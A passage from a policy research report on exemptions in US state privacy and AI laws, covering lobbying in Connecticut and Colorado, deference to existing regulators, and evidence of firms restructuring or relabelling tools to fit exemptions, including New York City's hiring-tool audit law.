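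### What consumer, labour and civil-rights groups won

Opponents of the exemptions have also written model laws. EPIC's model privacy act has only narrow, data-level exemptions, according to its announcement *CFPB Publishes Report Warning States of Risks of Exempting Financial Institutions* (2024). The Communications Workers of America, a union, offers its own text in *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) and warns members there about "Workday Bills".

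Consumer and privacy groups had fewer people in the statehouses. Feathers and Ng found that Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group to call for stronger protections at Utah's public hearings. After Virginia passed its act, no consumer or privacy group had a seat on the ten-member committee that advised on implementing it. Marsden defended his reliance on business by saying that nobody else had been trying to write anything. Consumer Reports gave some support to Connecticut's 2022 act, but according to Zeng and colleagues it did so only to prevent a weaker version.

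Consumer Reports and EPIC made their clearest gain in Connecticut, which narrowed its GLBA exemption. Their 2025 letter to the committee, *S.B. 1356 An Act Concerning Data Privacy, Online Monitoring, Social Media*, supported the bill that would have ended the entity-level exemptions. Consumer Reports says the two groups' model bill drew partly on the attorney general's 2024 recommendations, so their request and the attorney general's are not independent. The final act made part of that change for finance and none of it for hospitals.

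The two groups also praised the bill's limit on data collection, which would have let companies collect only what they needed to provide the product a customer requested. The final act instead ties the limit to whatever purposes the company has disclosed.

The NAACP of Connecticut may have had some influence on another clause. At the February hearing, it objected that the bill lacked specific language on discrimination. The raised bill only repeated the existing ban on processing data in breach of discrimination law. The final act adds that evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim under state discrimination law. The NAACP's influence is uncertain because its objection was general and the new wording also helps companies, which can cite their testing as a defence.

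### Deference to existing regulators

Legislators may exempt banks and hospitals without being lobbied, because they believe existing regulators already oversee them adequately. Lobbying would usually lead to the same exemptions, since closely regulated industries also tend to have active trade groups. The two explanations make different predictions about organisations that asked for an exemption but have no close supervisor, and about those that have a supervisor but did not ask.

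Connecticut's treatment of financial companies supports the deference explanation. Debt collectors asked to keep their exemption and lost it, while banks mostly kept theirs. The bank clause covers only companies that a banking regulator examines, which builds deference into the text. Brokers and investment advisers also received an exemption, although no group representing them appears in the summary of testimony. Kim reports concern about payday lenders and car dealerships, which would explain why the legislature narrowed the old exemption without any pressure from lobbyists.

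Deference to existing regulation does not explain why non-profits stayed exempt, because no federal privacy law comparable to GLBA or HIPAA covers data about a charity's donors or the people who use a food bank. No regulator routinely examines how charities handle that data either. Hospitals, business groups and care providers defended the exemption, warning about costs at a time of federal funding cuts. Legislators may have yielded to the lobbying or sympathised with charities.

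Hospitals are a harder case, because HIPAA regulates them but Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces the state's privacy law, wanted their exemption removed. Connecticut's *Office of the Attorney General's 2025 Enforcement Report* (2026) repeated the request, arguing that other states' laws lack such exemptions, although most of those laws do exempt HIPAA entities. If the legislature was deferring to a regulator, it chose the federal one over the attorney general.

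Banks lost their exemption in Colorado in 2026, although both explanations predict that they would have kept it, since they are closely supervised and have experienced lobbyists. Deference explains the clause for insurers well, since that clause refers to the state's insurance algorithm statute, but it explains the hospital clause poorly because HIPAA does not regulate automated decisions. The hospital clause more likely came from a request by the health-care industry, although no public document appears to prove this.

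## Whether firms rearrange themselves to fit an exemption

A company that never lobbied for an exemption may still be able to qualify for one by changing its structure, contracts or product labels while its activity stays much the same. If this practice, known as regulatory arbitrage, is common, gaps in protection will spread beyond the industries that legislators meant to exempt.

Being exempt is not in itself arbitrage. A Colorado hospital that ranks patients with software will owe them little explanation under the state's 2026 AI act because the legislature exempted hospitals, not because the hospital changed anything. A firm that avoids a rule by no longer using software isn't engaged in arbitrage either, because its activity has changed. Evidence of arbitrage therefore has to show that the firm changed something, that it did so because of the rule, and that people still face much the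 same decision. Most of the published evidence shows only one or two of these.

Firms can fit themselves to an exemption in four ways. They can claim an exempt status they already hold, or say they hold. They can acquire the status through a charter, an affiliate or another change in the kind of entity they are. They can work through an exempt partner or as its vendor. Or they can relabel a tool so that it falls outside a law's definitions.

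### Claiming an exempt status

The most detailed account of firms' claims about whether federal law covers them is EPIC's July 2025 paper on data brokers, the companies that collect and sell information about people. EPIC argues that overlapping laws encourage brokers to claim or disclaim federal coverage as it suits them.

Some data brokers disclaim coverage under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Spokeo, a people-search site, sells reports that can include criminal records and "wealth data". The company states in its website footer that it is not a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA and tells buyers not to use the site for credit, employment or tenant screening. PeopleFinder has a similar notice and refers employers to another company for background checks. If the disclaimers hold, these brokers avoid the FCRA's duties to let people see and dispute their files. But a disclaimer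 doesn't exempt them from state privacy laws, because the FCRA exemption in those laws protects only activity that the FCRA regulates.

EPIC worries that brokers might do the reverse. If a state gave people the right to make brokers delete their data, but exempted every company the FCRA covers, a people-search site could remove its footer, claim to be covered and change little else. The paper presents this as a hypothetical and identifies no broker that has done it.

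A survey of the statutes suggests that data brokers would seldom benefit from accepting FCRA coverage to gain an exemption from state registration laws. Of the four states with such laws, California, Oregon and Texas exempt brokers only for their FCRA activity, and Vermont has no FCRA exemption. A broker that accepted FCRA coverage would also have to stop selling the covered data for marketing. GLBA coverage imposes lighter duties, and the Texas registration law exempts GLBA institutions completely.

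Illinois's biometric privacy law exempts financial institutions under GLBA, and courts have considered whether universities qualify. Students sued several universities over remote exam software that scanned their faces and tracked their eyes. The universities argued that they were financial institutions because they offered and administered student loans. In 2022 a federal judge accepted this argument and dismissed the suit against DePaul University. In three other cases that EPIC describes, judges refused to dismiss at that stage. Two held that the universities' status was a question of fact, and the third rejected the argument on the facts the students had alleged.

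These cases show that an organisation few people would call a bank can sometimes use a bank's exemption. They are weak evidence of arbitrage, because the universities raised the exemption as a defence based on loans they already administered, and nothing in the paper's account suggests that any of them began lending to escape the biometric law. The one success in four also can't be used to estimate how often the defence works, since the paper chose the cases as warnings.

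The AI laws leave less room for such claims in finance. Texas exempts federally insured institutions from its discrimination ban, so a university could not qualify by lending to students, and anyone can check whether a bank has federal insurance.

### Acquiring the status

The best measurements of how businesses respond to uneven rules come from mortgage lending. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) studies "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits and so escape much of the regulation that applies to banks. Shadow banks' share of new US home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

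To test whether regulation contributed, the researchers used four increases in the burden on banks. These concerned capital requirements, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, mortgage lawsuits, and the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor when the Office of Thrift Supervision closed. Each increase affected some places more than others, so the researchers could compare the change in lending where the burden rose a lot with the change where it rose less, a method called difference in differences.

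Banks shrank in the markets where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks partly replaced them. In a separate model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attributed roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and roughly 30% to technology. Online lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other lenders, or about $420 to $480 a year on a $300,000 loan, apparently because borrowers valued the service. Online lenders also seemed to set interest rates using different information.

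The 60% figure depends on the model's assumptions and does not count firms that restructured. If a bank makes fewer mortgages and a separate company makes more, some borrowers end up with a lender under lighter rules, though neither firm has necessarily changed its legal form. Seru (2019), one of the co-authors, argued in a lecture that any analysis of a policy should examine its effects on banks and shadow banks side by side. A study of an AI law should likewise check both whether firms restructure and whether customers move from covered firms to exempt ones.

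In lending, as in the use of AI, two firms can offer the same service under different rules, and the customer may not know which rules apply. But a capital requirement burdens a firm much more than Colorado's 2026 act does. The requirement limits how much a bank can lend with the money its owners put in, while the act adds little more for a lender than a longer refusal notice and some human reviews. A firm would therefore be less likely to reorganise to avoid the act than to avoid a capital requirement.

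Mortgage lending moved away from banks because banks had the heavier rules. An AI law that exempted banks would create the opposite incentive, giving other lenders a reason to obtain a bank charter. That would rarely be worthwhile, because the lender would take on bank supervision to avoid only a few duties to refused applicants. In Colorado it would gain nothing, because the 2026 act covers banks and other lenders alike.

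The mortgage research therefore supports the general claim that business moves when uneven rules are costly enough, but it can't provide an estimate for AI laws. Colorado's 2024 act, with its annual assessments and duty of care, would have been a closer comparison.

Firms can acquire an exempt status more cheaply in health care. A company that treats Denver patients by video from Utah falls outside Colorado's exemption for local health-care providers, but it could try to qualify by opening a small clinic in Denver. If its software kept ranking the same patients the same way, this would be arbitrage in the strict sense. A court might ask whether the company really operated from the clinic.

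A university that is a hybrid entity under HIPAA, with its student clinic as the designated health-care component, might be able to give up the designation and argue that the whole university is a covered entity and that its admissions software is therefore outside the Colorado act. It would then have to apply HIPAA's rules across the university, which probably makes this route unattractive.

Motive is hard to establish even when a company joins an exempt group. EPIC notes that Experian, one of the three large credit bureaus, bought NeuroID in August 2024. NeuroID analyses how people behave on websites, including when they open accounts and log in. In states that exempt a financial institution's affiliates, the purchase may have taken some of this data outside the state's privacy law. But Experian sells fraud prevention, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to buy NeuroID.

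### Working through an exempt partner

When an exemption extends to a firm's suppliers, a supplier can exploit it without reorganizing. The risk is greatest where having one exempt client exempts all of a supplier's business, as under entity-level HIPAA exemptions and the insurer clause in Colorado's 2024 act. A software company could, in theory, sign one small client just to get the exemption.

Colorado's 2026 act exempts business associates only for services to a covered entity, so a firm can't exempt all its work by becoming one. It can still move particular work under a covered entity's exemption. Suppose a finance company lends patients money for dental surgery and uses software to refuse some of them. The company must give those patients the explanation and review that the act requires. If the clinic offered the payment plan itself and hired the same company to score patients, both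 would probably be outside most of the act. The clinic could then sell the debts to the finance company, leaving the business arrangement largely unchanged.

The patient would lose the state rights, although ECOA would normally still require the creditor to give reasons for refusing credit. The plan might also count as financial assistance, in which case the clinic would have to disclose the software's role. These limits reduce the gain from the arrangement but don't remove it.

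Vendors have less reason to restructure in Texas. The state's exemption for insurers' developers covers only insurance services, so a developer that sold hiring software to an insurer would probably not be exempt. A developer that doesn't intend to discriminate also has little reason to restructure, because the ban it would escape is on intentional discrimination.

No published study appears to measure whether vendors have used these clauses. The obvious comparison in finance is an online lender that makes loans through a partner bank so that the interest rules of the bank's home state apply. The results in Buchak and colleagues don't help much here because they concern banks' and shadow banks' shares of the mortgage market, and a partnership can move work between firms without changing which firm's name is on the loan.

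### Relabelling a hiring tool

Most of the evidence on relabelling comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have the tool independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as human judgement. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%, the law applies. If it swaps the first two weights, the law probably does not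 apply, even though most of the same people would get the job.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the law's effects a few months after it began. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

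The employers with no visible report did not necessarily break the law. They might not have used such a tool, might have decided that their tool fell outside the definition, or might have hidden the report where no applicant would find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a firm is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

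The researchers' follow-up emails come closer to evidence on relabelling. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and the replies do not show whether any employer had changed its process or how it described its software to fall outside the law. Another employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

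Some employers responded in ways other than arbitrage. One told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is a real change for its applicants. Auditors in a companion study described clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, which clearly breaches the law. An employer might prefer that risk to publishing figures that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination suit. Only nine of the 386 results in the published audits were below 0.8, the conventional warning level for the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate.

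Later searches found more audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software above 98%. The difference overstates avoidance, because much tracking software only stores applications and would not meet the city's definition.

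The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In June 2025 the commissioner of its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told the city council that the agency had received few complaints and favoured an "education-first approach". The *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) adds that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

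The state comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies had already published audits, and that the agency took their names from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not detect an employer that had relabelled its tool, since such an employer would not have published an audit.

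The agency accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that no one had complained about, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But applicants can seldom complain about a tool that the employer has not disclosed, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

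Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the FTC, has more staff, a larger budget and a research division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentions no change to the legal requirements, and there appears to be no public case against an employer for relabelling a tool.

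New York's experience is therefore consistent with widespread relabelling but can't show how much there was. It does show that a definition based on the employer's internal process is hard to enforce when the employer alone decides whether it applies. Connecticut's 2026 law carries the same risk because it covers hiring software only if its output is a "substantial factor" (Cunningham and Witt 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Employers in Illinois have less to gain from relabelling because the state defines AI broadly and bans any use with a discriminatory effect.

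Colorado's draft rules presume material influence, so its attorney general would be in a better position than New York's agency, which has to find out how the employer weighed the score. But the presumption helps only once someone investigates, and a landlord that wrongly treats its tool as outside the act will not send a notice that could prompt a complaint.

### What would reveal arbitrage under the AI laws

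There is almost no direct evidence from the state AI laws yet. The Texas law has been in force only since January 2026, and its ban is so narrow that a lack of firms restructuring to fit an exemption there would be weak evidence about laws with heavier duties. Colorado's duties begin in January 2027, so its hospitals and vendors do not yet have a rule in force to avoid.

Researchers would need different records for each form of arbitrage.

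| Form | Records to collect | Sign of arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a status | Refusals of requests on the ground that the firm is exempt | A firm begins to claim a status only after the law starts, with no change in its business |
| Acquiring a status | Licences, company registrations and clinic addresses | More new clinics or affiliates in Colorado than in similar states, with the same software in use |
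| Using an exempt partner | Contracts between hospitals, finance companies and software vendors | Scoring work moves under a hospital's name while the vendor and model stay the same |
| Relabelling a tool | Product descriptions, settings and logs of scores and decisions | The label or weights change, but staff follow the software as often as before |

Logs of hiring decisions would be the most useful evidence. If a recruiter agreed with the software in 95 of 100 cases before a firm relabelled it as an organising aid, and still agreed in 95 afterwards, the firm has probably changed the label more than the process. Another warning sign would be a cluster of firms setting the weight of a score just below the legal threshold. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, since a recruiter and a good model may independently prefer the same applicants.

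Companies hold most of these records, and outsiders have no general right to see them. Colorado's attorney general could ask developers for a list of customers that use their software for lending, housing or hiring, which New York's agency never had. The attorney general could then check whether those customers send the required notices and question any that don't, though some may have a good explanation.

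The comparison also needs figures from before the firms adjusted. Firms have known the text of Colorado's act since May 2026, so some may already have changed their contracts or product descriptions before a December baseline. Archived web pages and dated contracts could show what the earlier versions said. Logs may be harder to recover, because a firm that thought the law didn't cover its software would have had little reason to keep them.
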